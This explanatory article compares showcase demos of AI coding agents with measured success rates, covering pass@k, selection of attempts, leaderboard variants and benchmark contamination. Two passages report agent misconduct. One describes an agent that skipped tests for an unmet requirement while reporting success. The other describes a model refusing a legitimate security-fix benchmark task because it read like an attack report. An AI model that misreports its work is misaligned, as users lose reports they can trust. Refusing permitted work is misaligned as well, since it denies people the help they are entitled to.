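# Hype and measured capability in public demonstrations of AI coding models

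## What a coding demonstration shows and what a measurement shows

Public demonstrations of AI coding models are programs that a company, researcher or enthusiast publishes to show what a model can build, such as a game, a website or occasionally a whole web browser. The models are language models, systems that learned to write text, including code, from very large amounts of existing text. A language model that reads and edits files and runs commands by itself to complete a programming task is called a coding agent. Most people with an opinion about coding agents probably formed it from showcases, which are results that somebody selected and published. Researchers give the same agents sets of tasks and count how many they finish. Showcases and counts often leave very different impressions, and a fair part of the disagreement over hype comes from people mistaking one for the other.

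The agents' basic ability to do software tasks is no longer in dispute. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model had failed in METR's earlier evaluations. By November, METR (2026) judged the newer Mythos 5.2 another substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

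### One prompt, and then ten changes

Suppose a user gives a model the prompt "make a block-building game". If that one prompt produces a playable game, with no later correction by the user, the game is a one-shot. The model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, files and instructions, such as Claude Code or Codex. A session is one continuous run of the agent. When a new session starts, the files remain, but the earlier conversation is missing unless someone supplies it.

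A demanding user might come back to the same game ten times with new requests. She wants worlds that save and load, water that flows downhill, a second player over the network, and then a limit on the water because the second player's screen keeps freezing. Around the seventh request, she changes her mind about the size of the blocks. Several of these requests conflict with decisions the agent made in its first few minutes. For example, the first version might keep the whole world in the memory of a single browser tab. Nobody watching a video of the game would notice, but it matters a great deal once she asks for a second player.

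Her ten requests together form a specification, a statement of what the software must do, that is far longer than the original four words. Programmers find out whether the code meets it by writing a test suite, a collection of automatic checks that run the program and compare what happens with what should happen. One check might place a block, save, reload, and confirm that the block is still there. Hidden tests are checks of this kind that the agent never sees. Rerunning the old checks after each change also catches regressions, which are failures of something that used to work.

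A developer who writes as iximiuz described both situations from experience, having used the agents of late 2025 and January 2026 on a working product of about 100,000 lines of code. A couple of prompts and perhaps half an hour produced a polished public profile page for the site's authors. The internal dashboard for editing those profiles went much worse. The agent missed about a fifth of the places that used an old data field, let in a security hole, and skipped the tests for a requirement it had not met while reporting success. The page and the dashboard together took two full days, against at least a week by hand, on iximiuz's estimate. A video of the profile page would have been perfectly honest, and a viewer would have learned nothing from it about the rest of those two days. (Newer models may well avoid these particular mistakes.)

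On a shared project, a programmer or an agent usually submits work as a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers accept or refuse. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding models, contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects and grades each attempted fix with automatic tests. Fixing these issues is closer to professional programming than generating a game from a single prompt, but still some way from it. MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) points out that SWE-bench tasks involve only a few hundred lines of code, while professional work includes migrating millions of lines and maintaining software for years.

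### Existence proof and success rate

A demonstration proves that a result happened at least once, under conditions the presenter chose. Let *p* be the chance that a given agent, in a given harness, turns the block-game prompt into a good game. One genuine video of a good game shows only that *p* is greater than zero. It is consistent with *p* = 0.95, and also with *p* = 0.05 if the presenter kept trying until an attempt succeeded. Two statistics quantify the difference between occasional and reliable success. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do.

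Showing that a model's success rate is greater than zero can still be news. A single real example disproves the claim that AI can't do something, such as write a working game from one sentence, no matter how many other attempts fail.

A measurement shows how often a model succeeds. The people running it fix the tasks, the number of attempts and the standard of success in advance, then count every attempt, including the failures. If a model produces seven good games in ten attempts, its estimated success rate is 70%, but with so few attempts the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. With 70 good games in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to about 60% to 78%.

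The demanding user needs a different measure, the chance that all ten of her requests go right. If each has a 90% chance of going right, independently of the others, that chance is about 35%. In practice the requests won't be independent, because an agent can repair an earlier mistake and a bad early design can harm all the work that follows. The calculation still shows how an agent that looks excellent on any single request can disappoint her most of the time.

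METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a good example of a measurement, partly because it is so easy to misread. METR rates the length of more than a hundred software tasks by how long human experts need to complete them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's calculation predicts it will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon, where it should succeed four times in five, is normally shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of several hours is therefore predicted to fail half the time on tasks of that length, and the figure comes from METR's set of tasks, so it doesn't show that the model can reliably finish any job of that size. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, says that people often misinterpreted the original chart.

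A success rate measured on one kind of work also can't be applied to another without justification. In METR's updated work, according to Newsroom America, models kept improving on tasks where a program can check the answer and did worse on tasks that call for judgment. For instance, when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own capability index. These results don't contradict the coding scores, because they come from different tasks with a different pass mark.

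Failed demonstrations deserve the same scrutiny as successful ones. In one test, iximiuz asked Claude Code and Codex to build a connection to Google's cloud storage, with encryption. The job looked ideal for an agent because it was small and precisely defined, and a fast test suite could confirm the result. Both agents failed after hours of work, and Claude Code concluded that the requirements were impossible to meet. The next day, iximiuz had Claude Code write a simpler version without encryption and then add the encryption, which took only a few minor changes. A sceptical post based on a screenshot from the first day would have been wrong about what agents cannot do.

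### Performance and competence

When people see a machine do something once, they usually infer what else it must be able to do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has criticized this inference for over a decade. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, distinguishes performance, the specific thing a machine did, from competence, the general ability we would credit to a person who did it. He points out that chess programs on a laptop outrank every human player but could not explain a move to a pupil. In his other example, an image system of the time could correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but could also label a collage of body parts "baby".

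Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, describes how people make this mistake. They hear that a machine has done a task and credit it with the competence of a person who could do that task. The inference is mostly sound for people. Somebody who can build a block game from nothing in an afternoon can almost certainly repair its save files, because both draw on the same years of practice. Viewers apply the same inference to a model without noticing, but it may not hold. *Large Language Models* (2024), an economics paper on how to use such systems in research, collects cases where it did not. For example, it cites models that coped with programming tasks when the positions in a list counted from 0 but failed when they counted from 1, a change that would stop few human programmers.

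The problem is older than language models. Between 1968 and 1970, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT, a program that moved simulated blocks in response to typed English. In its sample conversation, SHRDLU works out what "it" refers to, answers questions about its earlier actions, and gives reasons for its moves. A person who could hold that conversation could hold many others about blocks. But in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, Winograd (1991) explained that he had worked through the dialogue line by line, and that other questions had some chance of getting an answer if they were reasonably close to those in it. Nobody tried to make SHRDLU usable by strangers, and Winograd recalled that the "pressure was for something you could demo."

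Brooks argues from anecdote, but researchers have also studied the same habit in experiments. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had done on a different question, and let them revise their guess. They collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their guess at all, so viewers generalise selectively, between tasks that look related.

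People decide which questions to give a model based on their opinion of it. If *h(x|f)* is the share of use that people give to question *x* after forming an opinion of model *f*, and *t(x, f(x))* is 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then the model's performance in use is the sum of *h(x|f)·t(x, f(x))* over all questions. Improving a model raises *t*, but it can also shift use towards questions the model gets wrong. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the advanced answers trusts it with all of mathematics, and ends up with more errors than a user of a weaker model that can clearly do only arithmetic.

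The data gives this some support. Among eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when a user would rely on any answer with a better than even chance of being right, and worst when the user demanded 99% confidence. The second result is weak, though, because GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the top model 0.392, and the expectations came from a statistical model of the survey answers. In a small side experiment with two kinds of question, people also predicted other people's answers better than they predicted a language model's.

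In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. The model got 82% right and the average person 67%, but how hard people found a problem had no correlation with whether the model solved it. Participants who had to predict the model's results still relied on how hard the problems were for people. Their expectations rose most when the model solved a problem that people find hard, and fell most when it failed an easy one. In a coding showcase, writing a game looks very hard to someone who has never programmed, so a one-shot game leads them to expect too much of the model on other tasks. A silly mistake that no human programmer would make then lowers their expectations too far.

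The AI's presentation also affected how much work people gave it. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a version in which people did better on the easy problems and the AI did better on the hard ones, so the sensible choice was to split the work. When the AI had a name and its answers appeared as though someone were typing them, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when the experimenters described it as a black box. The groups had only about sixty people each, but the result fits the conclusion of *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) that people expect an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they don't.

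All of these experiments used models that are now several generations old, but the habit they found in viewers has probably changed less than the models have. How badly that habit misleads viewers now depends on how uneven today's models are. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks repeats his point that observers overestimate general competence from one task, then adds that language models "cannot reason at all". That second claim is hard to reconcile with what METR has since measured. It also doesn't follow from the first, because a performance can be weak evidence of competence even when the model is competent.

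Brooks's advice on what would count as better evidence is sound. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he puts getting something to work at scale orders of magnitude above getting it to work at first, and in another 2026 blog post he defines a solid demonstration as "one that works again and again". For the block game, that would mean many fresh attempts at the same prompt, followed by the ten changes.

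## How the attempt that gets shown is selected

Suppose a model turns the prompt for the block game into a good game 20% of the time. Someone who runs the prompt once will probably be disappointed, but someone who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one good game (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and can record that one. The video will therefore most likely come from the person with ten tries, even though someone who needs three good games in a row from the same model has only a 0.8% chance of getting them (0.2³).

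That video is weak evidence that the model is reliable. If the presenter had promised to run the prompt once and publish the result, a model that succeeds 95% of the time would be 4.75 times as likely to produce a good video as the 20% model, so a good video would be decent evidence of reliability. With ten private attempts, the chance of at least one good result is 89% for the 20% model and nearly 100% for the 95% model. The ratio falls to about 1.1, so the video barely helps a viewer tell the two apart. It is still evidence that the model isn't very poor, because one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would have only about a 10% chance of producing a good game in ten tries.

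Viewers need to know how many attempts were made, and preferably to see the discarded ones, since nine near misses suggest a very different model from nine blank screens. They also need to know about any edits made by hand. Suppose two of ten generated games work, and three more fail only because of a missing file that a programmer can add in a minute. A presenter who adds the file without saying so gets five working games, while a viewer who can't program would get two. Presenters can also select a good result by rewording the prompt until one version works. Hardly any viewer can afford to repeat something as large as the web browser that Cursor's agents wrote, so viewers depend on the company's account of it.

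### A thousand people with the same prompt

Selection can happen even when everyone runs the prompt only once. Suppose 1,000 people each try it, with a 1% chance of a stunning result. About ten get one and post it. The other 990 or so get something mediocre and have little reason to tell anyone. Each of the ten can truthfully write that it worked the first time. Asking them how many attempts they made doesn't help, because the viewer needs to know how many other people tried, and the posters don't know that either.

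The number of striking posts is also a poor guide to whether models are improving, because it can double if the success rate doubles or if twice as many people try. Many people try a well-publicised model in the first week after its release, so some of the striking results that follow would have appeared even if the new model were no better than the old one.

The platform then chooses among the posts. If each of the 1,000 people makes ten attempts, and each attempt has a 1% chance of a stunning result, about 96 people end up with something to post. If the chance is 0.1%, about ten do. If the platform promotes the three most striking posts, most viewers see three stunning games either way, although one model succeeds ten times as often as the other. To correct for this, viewers would need to know how many posts the platform chose from and how it ranked them.

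People also select which failures to post. A model that answers a simple question correctly 98% of the time will still give a wrong answer to about 20 of every 1,000 people who ask it, and people like to share silly mistakes by celebrated models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) started from widely shared posts of this kind, then added new questions, keeping only those that at least one model had failed and where a failure had "shock value". This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting questions over-represent what models get wrong. In the same week, people could easily post both the ten brilliant games and the twenty absurd mistakes from one model, all honestly.

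### Calculating pass@k and pass^k

Pass@1 is a model's success rate on a single attempt. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so it is the relevant measure for someone who has the model make ten games and keeps the best. Someone who needs three good games in a row depends on pass^3, the chance that all three succeed.

To estimate pass@k and pass^k, run a task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, which is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. There are C(n, k) ways to choose *k* of the runs. Of these, C(n−c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. So:

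pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If seven of an agent's ten block games are good, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten. Only one of these choices has no good games, so pass@3, the chance that at least one of the three is good, is 99.2%. In 35 of them all three games are good, so pass^3, the chance of that happening, is 29.2%. Somebody who keeps the best of three games is therefore almost certain to get a good one, while somebody who needs all three to be good will usually be disappointed. For a whole benchmark, researchers average the result over all the tasks.

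The first formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who credit the metric itself to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. They warn against the obvious shortcut of putting the measured success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. On average this gives too low a figure for pass@k, and the matching shortcut pᵏ gives too high a figure for pass^k. (For the seven games, the shortcuts give 97.3% and 34.3%.)

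Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model whose name the company later reused for its harness. The model solved 28.8% of 164 short Python problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. On one of their example problems, a single attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, but 100 attempts would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one correct solution. A presenter who made that many attempts could plausibly have shown Codex solving a problem it almost always failed.

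*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request properly every time. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% when all eight attempts had to succeed (pass^8). If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have been dependable on some tasks and very weak on others.

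How a model's successes are distributed across tasks matters a lot for showcases. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, as does a model that solves every task half the time. The consistent model's pass@3 and pass^3 are also 50%, while the erratic model's are 87.5% and 12.5%. The erratic model will therefore provide material for many more impressive videos, but it will be much less useful to anyone who needs the same job done three times.

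### Repeated trials on coding benchmarks

For small, well-defined changes, the best current models show only a narrow gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tests each model on 21 tasks in an application built with Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for making websites. It runs every task three times and grades the code with hidden tests. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of its 63 runs, or 92%, and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once, for a pass@3 of 95%. The task it never solved accounts for three of the five failed runs. The other two failures were on either one task or two, so the model solved 18 or 19 tasks every time, a pass^3 of 86% or 90%.

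Extra attempts help only when failures are partly due to chance. Claude Fable 5 failed all three runs of a security task because the task was worded like a report on a simulated attack, and the model refused to do it. A fourth run would probably have failed too. The later Fable 5.1 read the same report and fixed every problem it listed.

Fable 5.1 had completed around 95% of the tasks in preliminary runs, but instead of selecting that higher score, Kryukov and Petrov put the official 92% on the leaderboard and told readers that the model had been unlucky. They also gave readers information of a kind that very few showcases provide. For the first two rounds, they published all 792 runs, with every command, code change and verdict, and advised readers to allow for about five points of noise either way.

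Harder tasks leave far more room to choose which attempt to show. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes three trials per model on tasks that engineers at the data company Snorkel AI and its partners drew from real pull requests. A task counts as solved only if the change passes the tests and meets standards of code quality. In July, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied with a pass@1 of 34.7%, or 33 tasks each. Fable 5 led the leaderboard on both pass@3 and pass^3, so its advantage appeared only with repeated trials.

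The three models hadn't solved the same 33 tasks, though. All three solved 13 of the 95 scored tasks, and at least one of them solved 55. Someone who gave every task to all three models and kept the best answer could have shown a success on 58% of the tasks, although no single model solved much more than a third. By late November, Claude Opus 5.5 had raised the best pass@1 on Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* to 39.3%. Six of the 50 public tasks had a solve rate of 11%. A video of an agent completing one of those six would show real senior-level work on a task that the leading agents usually fail.

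In two other tests from 2026, agents scored much higher when one success in several runs was enough than when every run had to succeed. *SWE-Together* (2026) measures coding agents in sessions with a user who can correct them. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 58% of single runs, and on 48% when two runs both had to succeed. Those figures imply that at least one of the two runs succeeded about 68% of the time, 20 points more often than both did. The gap was wider in *E-Bench* (2026), where agents must make exact changes to a product's data through its tools. Kimi K3 scored 87.6% when at least one of three runs had to succeed (pass@3) and 58.8% when all three did (pass^3). Even on questions that are easy for people, Kelly and colleagues found that the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer four versions of a question correctly four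 times each.

A leaderboard percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the counting rule. CodeAgentBench's *SWE-Bench-Pro agent results* (2026) ranks agents by pass@3 by default, which counts a task as solved if any of three runs succeeds, and its best score in June was 37.7%. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a similar best score of 38.8%, but that figure is an average over eight runs of each task, and the tasks are different. EvoCode-Bench, which changes the requirements as it goes along, has a best-of-four score.

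### Choosing which variant goes on the leaderboard

Selection can also happen before a model reaches a leaderboard. Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a chess-style rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies had privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which also enters models on the site, and they disclose this.

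A model's measured rating depends partly on its quality and partly on which users happen to vote on which answers. If a company tests several variants and publishes the highest rating, that rating will on average be higher than a typical variant's, even when all the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

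LMArena's operators disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error of the identical copies overlapped, so nobody should have expected equal scores. The operators also rejected a simulation in which private testing raised ratings by as much as 100 points, because the researchers had themselves chosen how much the variants differed in quality. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new users vote. The operators added that helping a company find its best model is good.

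Both sides are partly right, because a company that picks its top variant may be picking luck, quality or both. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way. With margins that wide, luck alone would raise the best of 27 identical copies by about 20 points on average, which is enough to change places on a crowded leaderboard but far less than 100. LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck. They leave any real difference between variants in place, as they should, although a variant that wins votes on one website may not be better at anything else. A showcase video gets no similar correction, because nobody reruns the prompt after release and adjusts the video to match.

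The operators have since changed some of the rules. Under Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model tested before release keeps a preliminary score until enough people have voted on the public version. A company that gives the public early access through the site must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and the site keeps a public list of retired models. But companies may still privately test several variants and see their results, and may withdraw a variant before its rating settles. The site still does not permanently publish every score, which was Singh and colleagues' main request.

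### When the best of many attempts is a fair measure

The number of failed drafts often doesn't matter if the good one is easy to recognise. Programmers try things, run the tests and throw away what doesn't work, and Chen and colleagues defended repeated sampling as an approximation of this process. Repeated sampling can also be very cheap. In the Rails benchmark, a run of Fable 5.1 cost about $1.20, and a run of the weaker GLM 5.3 Flash, which still passed 83% of the time, cost about five cents. If a test suite can reliably identify the correct answer, a user may reasonably buy ten attempts and judge the model by its pass@10.

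Recognising a good attempt is hard. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of someone who already has the tests and uses them to choose. They tested a version of Codex with extra training, which solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each problem and the tests to choose between them, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so about five-sixths of the gain from extra attempts depended on the tests.

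Today's agents write much better code, but they still need an outside check. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) asked coding agents whether a given implementation was correct, and they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. An agent that judges ten of its own drafts this way can't be relied on to pick the good one.

Whether the best of ten attempts is a fair test for the block game depends on what the user wants. It fairly tests whether a model can produce a pleasant toy, because anyone can tell within a minute whether the blocks look right and the controls respond. But checking that a saved world survives a crash, or that two players always see the same water, takes careful testing, and a user who can't do that testing can't tell which of the ten games to keep. Picking the best of many attempts also works only if the failed ones do no harm. A bad draft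 of a game costs about a dollar, but an agent that refunds the wrong customer on its first attempt has already sent the money.

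## Why familiar and loosely specified tasks make good showcases

Presenters choose which task to show as well as which attempt, and they often choose a famous game. Viewers recognise it immediately, and it almost certainly appeared many times in the model's training data. In February 2026, Scott Hanselman, a programmer at Microsoft, objected to this habit in *The danger of glamourizing one shots*. He wrote that anyone impressed by a one-shot of Minecraft should consider "how much semantic heavy lifting" the game's name is doing in the prompt.

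### What the word "Minecraft" specifies

A model can infer from the name "Minecraft" that the world is made of cubes on a grid, that the player sees it in first person, and that she can dig out any block and put it somewhere else. The name also implies grass on top of dirt, trees, caves, and a row of blocks to pick from at the bottom of the screen. A programmer who had never heard of Minecraft would need pages of description to build the same thing. Hanselman therefore suggests asking for the game without using its name. He also expects a famous game generated from a single prompt to be "the most mid version" of it, like a face drawn from memory with closed eyes.

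Leaving out the game's name isn't quite enough, because "block-building game" still identifies the same product. A stricter test would also include rules that a remembered version of the game would break.

Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) had already tried something similar with board games in *Boardwalk*. They wrote out the rules of 12 games, six famous ones such as chess and checkers and six obscure ones, and disguised the names (tic-tac-toe became "Peridot", with A and V instead of X and O). They then asked three models from early 2025 to program each game in three different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the three, produced a faultless game in 20 of 36 attempts. The famous games accounted for about 56% of all faultless results and 28% of unplayable ones. If fame had made no difference, both shares would have been about half. Becker and colleagues warn that they didn't measure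 how hard each game is to program, and a model may well recognise chess under another name.

Most of the checkers programs omitted the rule that a player who can capture must do so, although it was in the prompt. Many people play without that rule, so a viewer might never notice.

In *Spec2Game*, Cai, Ma and colleagues (2026) found little sign that newer models depend on familiar rules. They wrote detailed specifications for 15 small games, including Snake and Tetris, then made nine variants of each, changing one main rule or design choice per variant. The variants' average score was lower than the original game's in 47 of the 90 combinations of model and game, and higher in the other 43. However, the original specifications already contained some unusual rules, so the comparison can't show how much easier ordinary Tetris would have been.

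These results suggest that models can follow unfamiliar rules reasonably well when someone writes them down. Hanselman is still right that a famous game's name supplies rules nobody wrote down, and a viewer can't tell from the finished game whether the model could have built it without them.

### Exercises and real projects

A typical showcase game is also self-contained, so it doesn't have to fit into existing code. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5, on both self-contained exercises and code from real projects. The models had to write classes, which are bundles of data and the functions that work on it. Other researchers had written 100 of the classes as exercises, and 400 came from open-source Python projects. The models received an outline of each class, with the names of its functions and any comments describing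 them, and had to fill in the rest. They passed 84% to 89% of the automatically generated tests on the exercises, but only 25% to 34% on the real classes.

Half of the real classes came from an old collection that developers have often used to train models. The other half came from projects created after March 31, 2025, too late for any of the seven models to have seen them. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same, which counts against the idea that models do well on whatever code they have already seen. (The old collection contained separate functions rather than whole classes, so this is an indirect test of memory.)

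A more likely explanation is that real classes depend on the rest of their project, which the models couldn't see. Rahman and colleagues found a similar gap among classes with few such dependencies, but acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of missing context and harder code. A current coding agent can open the other files and run the program, so it should score much higher. A new one-file game has no other project code to depend on.

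### When the answers are in the training data

Familiarity can take a more direct form in SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from public projects. The correct fixes are public too, so models can learn them in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for this in which GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Given only the ID of one task, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of that task's description and fix, including the line numbers.

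OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had serious faults in the tests or the description. Those tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the engineers reviewed only troublesome tasks.

The two problems can combine. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had a setting of that name. It filled the gap in the specification from memory, much as a model does when somebody types "Minecraft". OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks.

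The best models' scores on the replacement rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Memorised answers seem to have been a smaller problem this time, since no model in OpenAI's earlier check could recite a complete fix.

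The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, found other reasons for caution in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. GPT-5.4 mini solved 50.7% of the tasks in the Codex harness but only 38.3% in a plain command-line one. Agents could also find published fixes during the test until the center changed its setup. Some of the rise in SWE-bench Pro scores is surely real improvement, but the scores alone can't show how much.

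### What "a space shooter" leaves open

The prompt "make a space shooter" doesn't specify whether the player looks down from above or out of a cockpit, whether the ship moves freely or only left and right, what the enemies do, how scoring works, or whether the game ever ends. Any of these choices would satisfy the prompt, so if 1,000 runs produce 1,000 playable games, all of them count as successes.

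Now add five requirements:

1. The ship keeps drifting when the player releases the thrust key, and a ship that leaves one edge of the screen reappears at the opposite edge.
2. Ten shots within five seconds overheat the gun, which then locks for exactly three seconds.
3. Enemies can destroy each other with stray shots, but the player scores nothing for it.
4. Pausing freezes everything, including the gun's three seconds.
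5. Closing the browser and reopening it restores the same game, with every ship, shot and timer as it was.

Perhaps 200 of the 1,000 games have a drifting ship that wraps around the screen, as in the arcade game Asteroids. Perhaps ten of those also have a gun that overheats, and quite possibly none of the ten locks it for exactly three seconds after ten shots. (These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones support the same conclusion.) The model can now succeed only by following the requirements. The requirements also affect one another, since the saved game has to record how much of the gun's three-second lock is left. A game that locks the gun for four seconds would satisfy the first prompt but fail the second, even if it is more fun to play.

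Cai and colleagues measured something similar by having three models build each of the 15 games twice, once from a minimal description and once from a detailed specification. They scored both versions against the same full specification. The average score was 50.6 out of 100 with the minimal description and 68.6 with the detailed one. The games built from minimal descriptions may have been good even though they didn't match the full specification, and a user who had typed only the short description would have had little reason to complain.

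Even with detailed instructions, the models did best on what a viewer sees first. In the main comparison, 14 models produced 630 games, of which 387 passed every check that the program started, ran and closed properly. Of these, 87 scored below 60 for following the specification. Across all 630, the games averaged 81 for having the right objects, but 46 for rules and 44 for goals and endings. Appearance scored 70, but visual feedback on events in the game scored 32. The set-up was harsh because the models had to write each file in turn without running the game. A coding agent that can play its own game and fix what goes wrong should do better.

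Loose prompts are realistic, however. In *WebCraftBench*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) collected 369 requests that people had made to an app-building service inside a large company. Half were no longer than 105 characters, and 63.4% left part of the task unspecified. A one-line prompt therefore tests how well a model guesses what people want, which is a useful skill but a different one from building exactly what they asked for.

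### Voting on generated apps

Voting websites collect quick judgments of such apps on a large scale. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, launched a version for web apps in December 2024 and, according to InfoQ (2025), replaced it with Code Arena in November 2025. As on Chatbot Arena, voters compare two anonymous models, but each model builds an app instead of writing an answer. Arena wants voters to consider whether the app works, how easy it is to use and how well it matches the request, as well as how it looks. Voters can try the apps and read the code, but the voting buttons appear as soon as they have opened both previews (Arena, 2026), so they decide how much to test. A few minutes of clicking is unlikely to reveal a security hole or code that another programmer would struggle to extend.

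The original site, WebDev Arena, scored models using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two models' scores gives the probability that one beats the other. The scores depend only on the result of each vote, so a vote for nicer colours counts as much as a vote against an app that crashes. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that voters saw faulty apps as well as working ones. In early 2025, 18% of votes were for "both bad", so voters did notice many of the failures.

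Familiar tasks were common on the site. Arena sorted the requests by topic and found that 12.1% were for games and 11.6% for clones of existing products. Many votes also came from the sample prompts on the front page. Removing duplicates cut the total from 103,096 votes to 61,473, but the ranking hardly changed.

Liu and colleagues checked votes against a more thorough test. An AI agent clicked through each app, using a record of which code had already run to find features it hadn't tried. AI judges then scored the app's looks, its usability and how well it met the request. Voters chose the app with the higher total score in 168 of 197 pairs, or 85.3%. Among the 50 pairs with the widest score gaps, the only disagreement came from a voter who preferred a polished app that crashed on its main function to a plainer one that worked. The overall agreement rate makes the votes look somewhat more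 reliable than they were, because looks made up a third of the score and reviewers had corrected careless votes beforehand.

The same study shows why a leaderboard that averages thousands of votes can be fairly sound while a showcase of one app misleads. Across 17 models, average scores for looks and usability had a correlation of 0.85. Across individual apps, the correlation was only 0.36. A model that usually makes attractive apps is therefore probably a good model, but one attractive app is weak evidence that the app works.

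*ArtifactsBench* (2025), an automated test of generated apps, ranked models in almost the same order as WebDev Arena's voters. It placed OpenAI's o3-mini slightly higher than they did, apparently because voters gave less weight to qualities such as robustness. In *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), models whose games worked better also got higher ratings from people, but those ratings differed less between models than the functional scores did. Someone who only looks at the games may therefore underestimate how much two models differ.

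People find more faults when they keep using an app. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, studied 67 conversations in which Arena users built games with an agent over many messages. From the users' complaints, they extracted 323 requirements that the games had failed, such as letting the player stand on a platform without falling through. Because they started from complaints, this count does not give a failure rate. An AI judge that only read the code recognised 63.0% of these faults, and one that also played the games recognised 71.1%.

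A short recording can hide such faults even when they are fundamental. *PlayCoder* (2026) describes a generated copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between pipes. The program ran without errors, but the bird could fly through the pipes, so the game never ended. A video of somebody playing well would not have shown the fault.

### Familiar work is often useful work

Hanselman's complaint about average results matters more for games than for most business software. An online shop needs a checkout that works the way customers expect, and an average invoice form is close to what an accountant needs. Programmers have built login pages, booking forms and dashboards many thousands of times. A model that can reliably produce another one saves work, whether or not it could have invented the design. The profile page that iximiuz got in about half an hour was this kind of job.

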